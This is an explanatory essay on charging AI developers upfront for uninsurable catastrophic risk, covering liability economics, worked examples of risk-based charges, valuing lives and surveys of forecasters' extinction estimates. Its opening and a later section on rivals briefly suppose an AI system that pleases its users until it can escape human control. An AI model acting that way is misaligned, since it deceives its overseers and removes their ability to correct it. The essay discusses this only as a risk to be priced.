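# Charging AI developers in advance for catastrophic risks that cannot be insured or compensated

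## What is an upfront charge for AI catastrophe risk, and why propose one?

An upfront charge for AI catastrophe risk is a compulsory payment that a developer of advanced artificial intelligence makes, usually to a government, before its systems have done any harm. The amount depends on how much harm the systems are likely to do. Proponents call the payment a tax, a levy, a fee or a contribution. It is meant for harm too large for any developer, insurer or court to remedy afterwards. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gave the examples of an AI model that helps someone launch a bioweapon attack and a system that does what its users want until it has a chance to escape human control. Experts disagree about how likely such events are and when they might happen.

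The reasoning comes from the economics of pollution. A factory saves money by dumping waste in a river, but the waste harms people downstream. Economists call this harm an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people other than those who decide on the activity. They have favoured taxes as a remedy since the work of Arthur Pigou, a British economist of the early twentieth century (Steven Shavell, *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, 2010). A Pigouvian charge equals the harm that an activity does to others. A factory owner who has to pay it will reduce the waste wherever that costs less than the damage it prevents.

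Unlike river pollution, which happens every day and which an inspector can measure, an AI catastrophe may never happen. A charge for it therefore has to rest on expected harm: the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible outcomes. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the example of a chemical plant where an accident could cost several million dollars but is so improbable that the expected harm is only about $100,000. Catastrophic AI risk is a more extreme case of this kind of tail risk, meaning a small probability of a very large loss. In most possible futures, a developer who pays for a tail risk will have paid for something that never occurred.

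The alternative is to charge only after harm has occurred, and the most common charge of this kind is damages in a lawsuit. Waiting has one great advantage, which Shavell illustrated with oil tankers. A court needs to measure only the harm from a spill that has happened, whereas a tax authority would have to estimate the risk of a spill from every ship. An upfront charge gives up this advantage, so anyone who proposes one needs a good reason.

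### The judgment-proof problem

The usual reason for proposing an upfront charge is that the people who cause the largest harms cannot pay for them. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when a court could award more in damages than the defendant can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 accident will treat it as a $30,000 accident, because he can lose no more than that. He will therefore engage in too much risky activity and take too little care while doing it. Shavell's corporate example was an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build a plant that it should not build, and may then spend too little on its safety.

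The argument fits in two lines of algebra. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, h the harm, and y the firm's assets. Society does best when the firm picks the x that minimises

x + p(x) × h

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, showed that a firm facing only lawsuits minimises something else:

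x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the probability that anyone sues after the harm, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. The two expressions match only if a suit is certain and the firm can pay in full. Otherwise the firm takes too little care, and Shavell noted that even a large firm can do this.

A developer worth $100 billion whose system could cause $10 trillion of harm can lose at most 1% of what it puts at risk. A precaution that lowers the probability of the disaster by one in a thousand saves the public $10 billion in expected harm but saves the developer $100 million, so a developer moved only by the threat of damages would refuse to spend $200 million on it. Once the harm passes $100 billion, any further harm also adds nothing to the developer's loss. Weil argues that if an AI system killed a million people, compensation would bankrupt the company, so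 the company has no financial reason to care whether the toll might be higher. After human extinction, or a collapse that destroyed the courts, no one could collect damages at all. In those cases q is zero, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer no reason to take care.

This model includes only financial incentives. The people who run AI companies also have reputations to lose and would die in an extinction like everyone else, which surely gives them some reason to be careful. But a founder's concern for their own life accounts for only one of the eight billion lives at stake, and rivalry between companies encourages them to take more risk.

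Shavell found that the problem is milder under the negligence rule, which makes a firm liable only if it took less than due care. A firm that takes due care avoids liability altogether, so it still has reason to do so when its assets are somewhat smaller than the harm. But a firm whose assets are small enough compared with the harm does better to be negligent and risk the suit. Weil also points out that AI safety is an unsolved technical problem, so a developer could follow every established practice and still release something dangerous. He adds that negligence cases tend to examine how carefully a defendant carried out an activity, and seldom whether the activity itself was reasonable.

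### Why charge before the harm?

Insurance would put an insurer's money behind the firm's, but judgment-proof firms buy too little of it when the choice is theirs. If the man with $30,000 bought full cover for his $100,000 accident, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that he could otherwise leave to his victims. Governments can make cover compulsory, as most American states do for drivers, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that this tends to improve care only where insurers can observe it, and weakens care where they cannot. For the largest losses, insurers run out of money too. Weil expects the losses from a million deaths to exceed any plausible policy, and Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, says in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. An upfront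 charge could avoid this problem because the developer pays for the expected harm and never has to find the money for the catastrophe itself. Liability needs injurers whose assets come close to the harm they might cause, as Shavell (2008) put it in *liability for accidents*, but a tax on expected harm does not.

Shavell claims only that a firm can "often" pay such a tax in full. If the $10 trillion disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening, its expected cost is $10 billion, which the $100 billion developer can afford. At one in a hundred, the charge would be $100 billion, which is everything the developer owns. A regulator might accept that result, since society would be better off without a project that cannot cover its own expected harm.

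Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds a fiscal argument. After a major disaster, a government cannot credibly refuse to help the victims or rescue an important industry, so taxpayers already bear much of the risk without being paid for it. Collecting money beforehand reduces that exposure. Trout concedes that the argument fails for existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, because governments could not pay compensation for them either. For those risks, an upfront charge is justified only if it changes what developers do or pays for prevention.

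Licences and safety rules also act before any harm occurs, and they are far more common than taxes on risk. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations for choosing between liability and such rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works better when private parties know more than the state. It is also often cheaper, because courts act only after something has gone wrong. Safety rules work better when injurers could not pay or would never be sued. These considerations conflict for catastrophic AI risk, because developers understand their systems better than the state does but could pay for almost none of the worst harm.

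In his 1983 model, Shavell assumed that the regulator cannot tell one firm's risk from another's and so sets a single standard to fit the average. Safe firms then take more care than they should, and dangerous firms take less. Combining the standard with liability usually gives the best result, because the threat of damages pushes the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires. The exception, which matters for AI, is when firms' assets are so small relative to the harm that liability adds nothing and only the standard makes them take care.

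However, a firm that only has to meet a standard pays nothing for the danger that remains, so it will still take on too many dangerous projects. The strongest economic case for an upfront charge over a standard is that a developer that has met every requirement must still pay for the remaining risk, and so has to consider whether the next, more powerful system is worth building.

Shavell concluded in his 2010 paper that liability should do as much as it can and that a tax should only cover what liability leaves uncorrected. A tax per tonne of oil shipped costs the same whether or not the tanker has a trained crew and good sonar, so in his model shipowners respond by shipping less oil and take no precautions. In a companion article, *The Corrective Tax versus Liability*, he used this weakness to help explain why governments have largely confined corrective taxes to pollution. His preference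 for liability does not carry over to AI catastrophes, because he left the judgment-proof problem out of the 2010 model and remarked only that it is less serious under a tax. His warning about precautions still applies, because a flat charge on computing power would give developers a reason to train fewer or smaller models but no reason to make any given model safer.

### Four payments that resemble it

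An insurance policyholder pays a premium in exchange for the insurer's promise to cover certain losses. An upfront charge need not come with such a promise, and the developer still owes whatever damages it can pay unless a statute changes this. Trout's 2024 scheme is a borderline case. The developer would pay the government an indemnity fee, with prices set by surveying experts, and the government would take over the losses. Trout describes the scheme as both insurance and a Pigouvian tax.

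An upfront charge applies to lawful activity, unlike a fine, which a company owes only if it breaks a rule. Careful developers therefore owe the charge too, although a well-designed charge would be lower for them than for careless ones.

Cost-recovery fees fund the regulator, so its budget determines their size. If an agency needs $50 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each pays $10 million, whether its models are harmless or could kill millions.

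The wider debate about taxing AI can also cause confusion, because most of it concerns jobs, public revenue and who gains from automation. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, separate three purposes that an AI tax can serve: correcting harmful activity, redistributing costs and gains, and funding regulators. A tax to replace lost wages or shrinking payroll revenue is redistributive, and its proper size depends on how many people lose work or how much profit the companies make. Those amounts have little to do with catastrophic risk, because a clerical program might displace a million workers without endangering anyone, and a model that can design pathogens might displace very few. The defining feature of an upfront charge for catastrophe risk is that its rate is based on expected harm, though the money could also serve another purpose, such as paying for inspectors.

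### The forms it takes, and what each must settle

Proposals take three main forms, which can overlap. A risk-based fee depends on a developer's estimated risk, so it can lower its bill by becoming safer. A catastrophe tax applies the same rate to some measurable quantity, such as computing power, for every developer in a class that lawmakers consider dangerous. Under the third form, developers pay into a fund reserved for a stated purpose, such as compensating victims or preventing the disaster.

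Whatever form the charge takes, someone has to estimate both the probability of the catastrophe and the harm in money. The event has no track record, and the harm includes deaths on a scale for which no court has ever awarded damages. Errors in the two estimates multiply, so if each is ten times too high, the charge is a hundred times too high.

It isn't obvious who should pay the charge. The company that trains a model, the company that builds a product on it and the owner of the data centre all contribute to the risk, and Faivre and Cen point out that taxing each one changes different decisions. The government also has to choose a tax base, the measurable quantity on which it levies the charge. It could use computing power, revenue or the number of training runs, which are all easier to observe than danger but are imperfect measures of it.

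The money from the charge could go into general government revenue or into a fund for victims. Trout would spend it on safety research that helps developers reduce the risks they are charged for. Saving the money to compensate victims is a real alternative for harms short of extinction, but after extinction there would be nobody left to compensate.

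## How large should the charge be?

An upfront charge should equal the part of the expected harm that a developer would otherwise leave to other people. Suppose a developer with assets A spends x on care, and its system could cause a larger harm, H, with probability p(x). Society wants x + p(x) × H to be as small as possible, but a judgment-proof developer minimises x + p(x) × A. The gap between the two is p(x) × (H − A). If the government charges the developer that amount, the developer's costs become

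x + p(x) × A + p(x) × (H − A) = x + p(x) × H

which are the same as society's. The developer then takes the right amount of care because that is the cheapest thing for it to do, and the government doesn't have to tell it which precautions to take.

In his 1986 paper, Shavell proved a similar result for insurance. If an injurer buys full cover at a fair price, and the insurer can see how careful he is, he takes the efficient amount of care, because each precaution lowers his premium by as much as it lowers the expected harm. Similarly, an upfront charge can reward only the care that a regulator can observe.

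The formula assumes that victims would collect everything the developer owns. If no court survived to award damages, A would drop out and the charge would be p(x) × H. The difference is small for the largest harms. Dropping A raises the charge by about 1% when H is a hundred times A.

### A worked example

Let H be $10,000 billion and A be $100 billion, and let the probability of catastrophe be

p(x) = 1% × e^(−x/2)

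with x in billions of dollars. The risk is 1% if the developer does nothing, and each billion it spends removes about 39% of the risk that is left.

Without a charge, the developer expects to lose 1% of its assets, or $1 billion. The first dollar spent on care would reduce that expected loss by only 50 cents, and later dollars would reduce it by less, so the developer spends nothing on care and the risk stays at 1%. Shavell showed that injurers take no care when their assets are low enough, and in this example the cut-off is $200 billion. Even a developer worth $1 trillion would spend only $3.2 billion and leave the risk at 0.2%.

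With the charge, the developer minimises x + 100 × e^(−x/2). It keeps spending on care until another dollar of care saves it only a dollar, which happens when e^(−x/2) equals 1/50. That gives x = 2 × ln 50, or about $7.8 billion. The risk falls to 0.02%, and the charge is 0.02% of $9,900 billion, or about $2 billion. The developer spends this much on care because it would owe a charge of $99 billion if it took none.

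The final bill is low only if money can remove nearly all of the risk. Suppose no one can remove half of the original 1%. The developer then spends $6.4 billion, which lowers the risk only to 0.52%, and pays a charge of about $51 billion, mostly for risk that it cannot remove.

### Flat and risk-based charges

Now suppose the government charges every developer the same amount, F. The developer minimises x + p(x) × A + F. Since F does not depend on x, the developer picks the same x as it would with no charge, which is zero in the example. A flat charge can affect only whether the developer goes ahead. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

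| Charge | Spent on care | Risk | Expected harm | Amount charged | Developer goes ahead if the project earns more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Risk-based | 7.8 | 0.02% | 2 | 2 | 9.8 |
| Low flat charge | 0 | 1% | 100 | 2 | 3 |
| High flat charge | 0 | 1% | 100 | 99 | 100 |

For example, a project might earn its developer $50 billion. Under the risk-based charge, the developer takes precautions and goes ahead, and society is about $40 billion better off. Under the low flat charge, set at what a careful developer ought to owe, the developer goes ahead without precautions and causes expected harm worth twice what it earns. Under the high flat charge, it abandons a project it could have made safe.

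If a government can only levy a flat charge, it should set the charge high. In Shavell's 2010 model, the best rate for a tax that ignores precautions is the expected harm from a careless firm. American nuclear indemnity fees also ignored precautions. The government multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so, as Trout points out, an operator could reduce the fee only by designing a smaller plant.

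A developer decides how careful to be based on how steeply the charge falls as it becomes safer, and whether to go ahead with a project based on the total charge. A government could therefore refund the same fixed sum to every developer without weakening their incentive to be careful, though more projects would then go ahead.

### What is a death worth?

Expressing H in dollars requires putting a price on deaths. Government agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At $10 million per life, the harm in the worked example is equivalent to a million deaths.

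Agencies have disagreed about whether every death should count the same. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, and withdrew it in February 2026. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who had told the commission that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. Roughly three in ten people alive are children, so doubling their value would raise the estimated cost of human extinction by about 30%, though errors in the estimated probability of extinction could easily be far larger.

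If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80 quadrillion, and a one in a million chance of killing everyone would carry a charge of $80 billion. For a developer with $100 billion, the formula amounts to a ban unless the developer can reduce the risk of extinction to about one in a million. One could object that the $10 million figure reflects American incomes, and that people in poorer countries pay less for safety because they have less to spend. Using local values would shrink the total, but a developer would then owe less for endangering a poor person than a rich one.

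### How much should society spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the value of a statistical life to AI. At $10 million per life, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than America's annual GDP per person, about $85,000, but it buys a better chance of living several more decades. If the danger will come once in the next 10 or 20 years, spending 5–10% of income each year could be appropriate, provided the money reduces the risk.

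Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the ideal amount. The comparison suggests only that people will give up a lot of income when a risk of that size seems real to them.

His model has one representative person who divides an income y between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk. Everyone either dies or survives at the end of a single period, which lasts ten years in the main case. The person maximises

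u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of life after the period, and β discounts that value because it comes later. The person should keep spending until giving up another dollar of consumption hurts as much as the extra chance of survival is worth. If s is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, this condition becomes

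s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

Jones starts with numbers he considers low. He supposes that raising spending by 1% cuts the risk by 0.01%, that the risk is 1%, and that remaining life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times a year's consumption of $56,000. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of GDP.

For the full calculation, he assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The next table shows how the results change when he varies one assumption at a time.

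| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |

These shares stay high because the value of life is so large compared with consumption, but they can drop abruptly to zero. The best share would be zero if the initial risk were 0.1%, or if spending were five times less effective than in the main case. Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. In slides from August 2025, Jones claimed more modestly that spending about $100 billion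 a year, or a third of 1% of US GDP, is straightforward to justify.

Jones's figures support a large budget for safety research, but they cannot be used to set the charge, because he asks what society should spend to reduce the risk, not what developers should owe for creating it. If no amount of money could make AI safer, he would recommend spending nothing, while the charge would be at its highest because all of the risk would remain. In his main case, a 0.67% risk remains after the spending. At $10 million per life, that is $67,000 of expected harm to each American, or about $23 trillion for the whole country, which no developer could pay.

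### Future generations and discounting

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Jones leaves them out of his main case, then adds one future generation the size of today's population. He values each of its members at twice a living person, because the average American is about 40 and has already lived half of a life. This addition raises the best spending share from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

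Some philosophers would set a much higher charge for extinction risk, because extinction could prevent trillions of future people from existing. Others hold that failing to bring people into existence does not harm them, and so would add nothing to the charge for those people. A government that wanted to charge for extinction risk would have to choose between these views, with little guidance from the courts, because people who are never born cannot sue.

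This choice matters much more if the developer cannot remove part of the risk. If H in the worked example were a thousand times larger, the developer would spend $21.6 billion on care instead of $7.8 billion, and the charge would still be about $2 billion because the extra care would make the catastrophe a thousand times less likely. But if half of the initial 1% were impossible to remove, the same increase in H would raise the charge from around $50 billion to around $50 trillion.

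Discounting, by contrast, lowers the charge. Jones reduces the value of the future by 1% a year, so a loss ten years away counts for 90% of its full value and one a century away for 37%. At 5% a year, the same losses would count for about 61% and less than 1%. The discount rate therefore makes a moderate difference to the charge for deaths in the next decade, and can reduce the value placed on distant generations to almost nothing.

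### Can expected harm be infinite?

The formula fails if the expected harm is infinite. Suppose a $1 trillion disaster has a 1% chance, and each disaster ten times larger is only five times less likely. The $1 trillion disaster adds $10 billion to the expected harm, the $10 trillion one adds $20 billion, the $100 trillion one adds $40 billion, and the total never stops growing. If each larger disaster were twenty times less likely, the contributions would be $10 billion, $5 billion, $2.5 billion and so on, adding up to $20 billion. Statisticians say the first set of probabilities has a fat tail, because the chance of an extreme outcome shrinks slowly as the outcome gets worse.

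The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails arise from the way people learn about catastrophes. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) starts with economic growth that follows a bell curve, which has thin tails. An economist has to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations, and the true width could always be larger than they suggest. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a new curve with fat tails, on which the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size. But as disasters get worse and people get poorer, the value of an extra dollar to them rises exponentially, which is eventually faster than any power can fall. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is therefore infinite, however many observations the economist has. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem". A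 society that took it literally would give up almost anything today to protect itself.

He knew that assuming a worst case avoids the infinity, and he did this by setting a floor on consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. If they would pay 100 times a year's consumption, which is close to the usual value of a single life, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. If they would pay 1,000 times, it is 0.1%. The expected value is then finite, but it depends on how much people would pay, which nobody knows, and it grows without limit as that amount rises.

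William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who pioneered the cost-benefit analysis of climate change, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions. One is that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, but real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when avoiding them costs too much. The theorem also requires a fat enough tail. Nordhaus studied declines in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that the worst were too rare to produce an infinite result, unless people were more averse to risk than economists normally observe. He also used ancient ice to estimate an upper limit on how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled.

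Historical evidence does not apply well to AI. Ice cores cannot put a limit on the damage from a superhuman system, and records of wars and commodity slumps are little help in estimating it. Nordhaus himself thought that something else might turn out to be the dismal event, and his candidates included asteroids and "robotic enslavement". His argument about infinite losses does apply to AI. If a government counts only people who are alive, at a fixed price per life, the harm from extinction is finite and cannot exceed $80 quadrillion. Weitzman's problem of infinite losses returns once the government also tries to price the loss of civilisation.

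Nordhaus also objected that the theorem contains no policies. The best policy can be finite even when the expected loss is infinite, because it depends on how much of the loss each dollar prevents. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect how much a government spends on asteroid defence. This argument works for safety spending, but a charge on all of the remaining risk would still be infinite. A government could avoid this by choosing a maximum value for H and charging as if nothing worse could happen. Trout would have a government agency put a value on each disaster and leave only the probabilities to a survey of experts, so an official would have to choose that maximum in public.

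### How should rivals share the charge?

When there are several developers racing instead of one, the obvious rule is to charge each for the risk it adds, which can depend on who else is in the race. Suppose the danger is that criminals will use a publicly available model to make a weapon. The first model that can help them creates a 1% risk. A rival's equally capable model, released a few months later, raises the total only to 1.1%, because the criminals already have what they need. With the same H and A as before, the first developer would owe $99 billion and the rival about $10 billion.

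The leader could object that its rival would have released the same thing soon afterwards. Removing either model would still leave a risk of about 1%, so each developer can say that it added only 0.1%. If the government accepted this argument from both, it would collect about $20 billion for $110 billion of expected harm. Charging developers in order of arrival avoids the shortfall and gives each of them a reason to let someone else go first. But the leader's objection has some force, because if the rival would have arrived six months later, the leader's decision exposed the world to most of the danger for only six extra months, though it also took away six months to prepare.

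The order matters much less if the danger is that a system will escape its developer's control. Each new system could escape independently of the others, so two developers that each create a 1% risk together create a 1.99% risk. Each should pay for its own system almost as if the other did not exist.

Racing can also make both developers less careful. Suppose one developer alone would create a 1% risk, but two in competition rush and create 3% each, for a total of 5.9%. If both pay in full for their own 3%, neither needs to pay for making the other hurry, because each is already charged for the risk its own hurrying adds. The case for charging the leader extra is strongest when its rivals pay nothing, perhaps because their country has no charge. Even then, the leader might reasonably object to paying for what foreign companies choose to do. Jones lists competition between AI companies among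 the questions he has not answered.

### Should the benefits count?

A developer does not receive all of the good that its systems do. If an AI system helps to cure a disease, most of the gain goes to patients. Economists usually think that governments should subsidise benefits of this kind for the same reason that they should tax harms. If E is the benefit to everyone else, the consistent charge is

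p(x) × (H − A) − E

In the worked example, if a project would earn its developer $5 billion and bring other people benefits (E) worth $20 billion, proper care and the full charge would still cost the developer $9.8 billion. The developer would therefore abandon the project, and society would lose a net gain of about $15 billion. Subtracting the $20 billion from the charge solves this. The subtraction doesn't change the developer's reasons for taking care, because E does not depend on care.

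However, the charge itself would be only $2 billion, so the government would have to pay the developer $18 billion. If it refused to pay and only let the bill fall to zero, the developer would stop improving safety at that point. It would spend $3.2 billion and leave the risk at 0.2%, ten times the best level. A government that wants to reward the benefits of AI should therefore pay for them separately and charge for the risk in full.

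The benefits of AI could outweigh a serious risk. In earlier work, summarised in his August 2025 slides, Jones asked what one-time chance of human extinction people should accept in return for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. Under one standard formula for how people value extra consumption, they should accept a 33% chance. If the value of extra consumption fell somewhat faster as people consumed more, the answer dropped to 2% or less. It rose again to about 25% if AI also halved death rates, because people then gained years of life as well as money. A small change in assumptions about what people want can therefore determine whether AI deserves a heavy charge or a subsidy.

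Regulators should be wary of large deductions. Developers would have a strong incentive to exaggerate their prospects of curing diseases, and those forecasts would be about as hard to check as forecasts of catastrophe. The deduction should also cover only the benefits that the risky project adds. If a rival would have found the same cure a year later, the deduction should count only the benefit of having it a year earlier. If a narrow system built only for medical research could find the cure without endangering anyone, a developer that builds a more dangerous system instead should get no deduction for the cure.

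## How well can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated?

A tenfold disagreement about the probability of an AI catastrophe leads to a tenfold disagreement about how much to charge developers. Forecasts of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity or do something comparably bad within the next century or so range from less than one in 100,000 to one in five. Nobody can yet show which end of that range is closer to the truth, though insurers and risk analysts have ways to improve on a guess.

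### What forecasters have said

The most detailed early forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. The other 80 were experts on threats to humanity, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. Participants made forecasts, debated them in teams and could then revise them. According to Rose Hadshar and the institute, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The organisers counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

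*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after months of argument neither side had moved the other much, although the organisers rewarded people for sharing their best arguments. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence to confirm what they already believe when no result will arrive in time to prove them wrong. In a smaller project in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

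AI Impacts, another research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a median answer of 5% for three versions of the question and 10% for a fourth. The similar answers suggest that the exact wording mattered little. But about 20,000 researchers were invited, and we don't know how those who didn't take part would have answered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens our existence.

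The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the forecasts of the newest large panel, which answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It covers two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100 in the slow scenario, and 10% in the rapid one. These figures are close to the 2022 forecasts of superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, for the same kind of catastrophe, which suggests that the two groups disagreed partly about how fast AI would improve.

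Some high estimates refer to much smaller disasters. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. The 2026 panel's median for the same date was 1%, even with rapid progress. But MIT's experts could count more than $100 billion in damage or a collapse of democratic norms as a catastrophe, while the panel was estimating the chance of more than 800 million deaths.

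### What the disagreement does to the bill

A rough calculation converts these forecasts into dollars. World output is about $105 trillion a year, so if extinction is valued at 20 years of output, the loss is $2,100 trillion. With the superforecasters' 0.38% probability of extinction, the expected harm is about $8 trillion. Spread over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, that is about $100 billion a year for the whole AI industry.

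The next table applies the same method to the other forecasts, counting a permanent loss of human power as equal to extinction. A catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people counts as a tenth of the loss from extinction, which is a minimum because such a catastrophe could kill many more.

| Who made the forecast | Outcome | Probability | Charge per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | $33 billion |
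| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | $100 billion |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | $820 billion |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar within 100 years | 5% | $1.05 trillion |
| Worried experts, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | $5.5 trillion |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people die by 2100 | 2% | At least $57 billion |
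| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die by 2100 | 10% | At least $280 billion |

Individual forecasters differ even more than these groups do. Hadshar lists an estimate by a forecaster named Fodor, who put the chance of extinction by 2120 at 0.0005%. At that probability, the charge would be about $110 million a year, 50,000 times less than under the worried experts' forecast.

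Twenty years of output is also a low value to place on humanity. Valuing each life at $10 million would make the loss 38 times larger, and the superforecasters' forecast would then imply a charge of about $4 trillion a year. The choice between these two valuations affects the charge more than the choice between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' forecasts, which differ eightfold.

Spreading the charge evenly over the century hides a larger disagreement about the near term. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, and the AI experts put it at 0.02%. Over the eight years from 2023 to 2030, those figures imply charges of about $260 million and $53 billion a year. The two groups' estimates therefore differ by a factor of 200 for the period in which a government would send the first bills, compared with a factor of eight for the whole century. An even charge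 based on the superforecasters' estimates would make today's companies pay mostly for the risk from systems that other companies may build after 2050.

The 2026 panel saw more danger in the near future. Its median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2030 at 1% if progress is rapid and 0.08% if it is slow. Those forecasts imply charges of at least $470 billion and $37 billion a year, respectively, until 2030.

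All of these figures apply to the whole industry. A developer that halved its own risk would hardly change a forecast about the world, so the forecasts could at most set the total charge, not each company's share.

### Why it is so hard to check the forecasts

Insurers can price car crashes because they have records of millions of them. These records also let them check whether their estimates are well calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the drivers given a 5% chance of crashing in a year do crash. No such record exists for AI catastrophes. Nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction, and survival would reveal little about which forecast was right. For example, suppose someone in 2022 thinks that the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives until 2100, that person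 should raise the superforecasters' chance of being right only from 50% to 50.7%.

To reward accuracy about dates after 2030, the organisers of the 2022 tournament gave higher scores to participants who were better at predicting what other participants would say. The Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey method that Trout would use to set fees, also asks people to predict each other's answers. The highest-scoring fifth of participants saw less danger, with a median forecast of extinction by 2100 of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. But these groups included only 16 superforecasters and five AI experts. The superforecasters also owed their better scores to predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had talked with for years, so the scores may reflect how well they knew each other more than how well they could predict the future.

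Scoring forecasts about the next few years has not helped to settle who is right about extinction. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July, and experts had given 8.6%. Experts were further off on some other topics, such as the cost of green hydrogen, which both groups underestimated. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute also found no correlation between how accurate people were on these questions and how much long-term danger they saw.

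The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress are still a reason to distrust the 0.38%. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely extinction would be if AI that could fully replace human labour, or change the world as much, arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. By their own reasoning, superforecasters who now expect such AI sooner should give a higher chance of extinction. But even if both groups agreed about the pace of progress, their medians would differ sixfold, so much of the dispute must be about what very capable AI would do.

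The AI systems whose risks are being forecast also keep changing. Participants in the tournament made their last revisions in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, asked teams to plan a biological attack with and without a language model, and found that the model made little difference. That result applies to a model that developers have since replaced several times. Drivers change little from one year to the next, but a new AI system may be able to do things that no earlier one could, and its developer may have added new safeguards.

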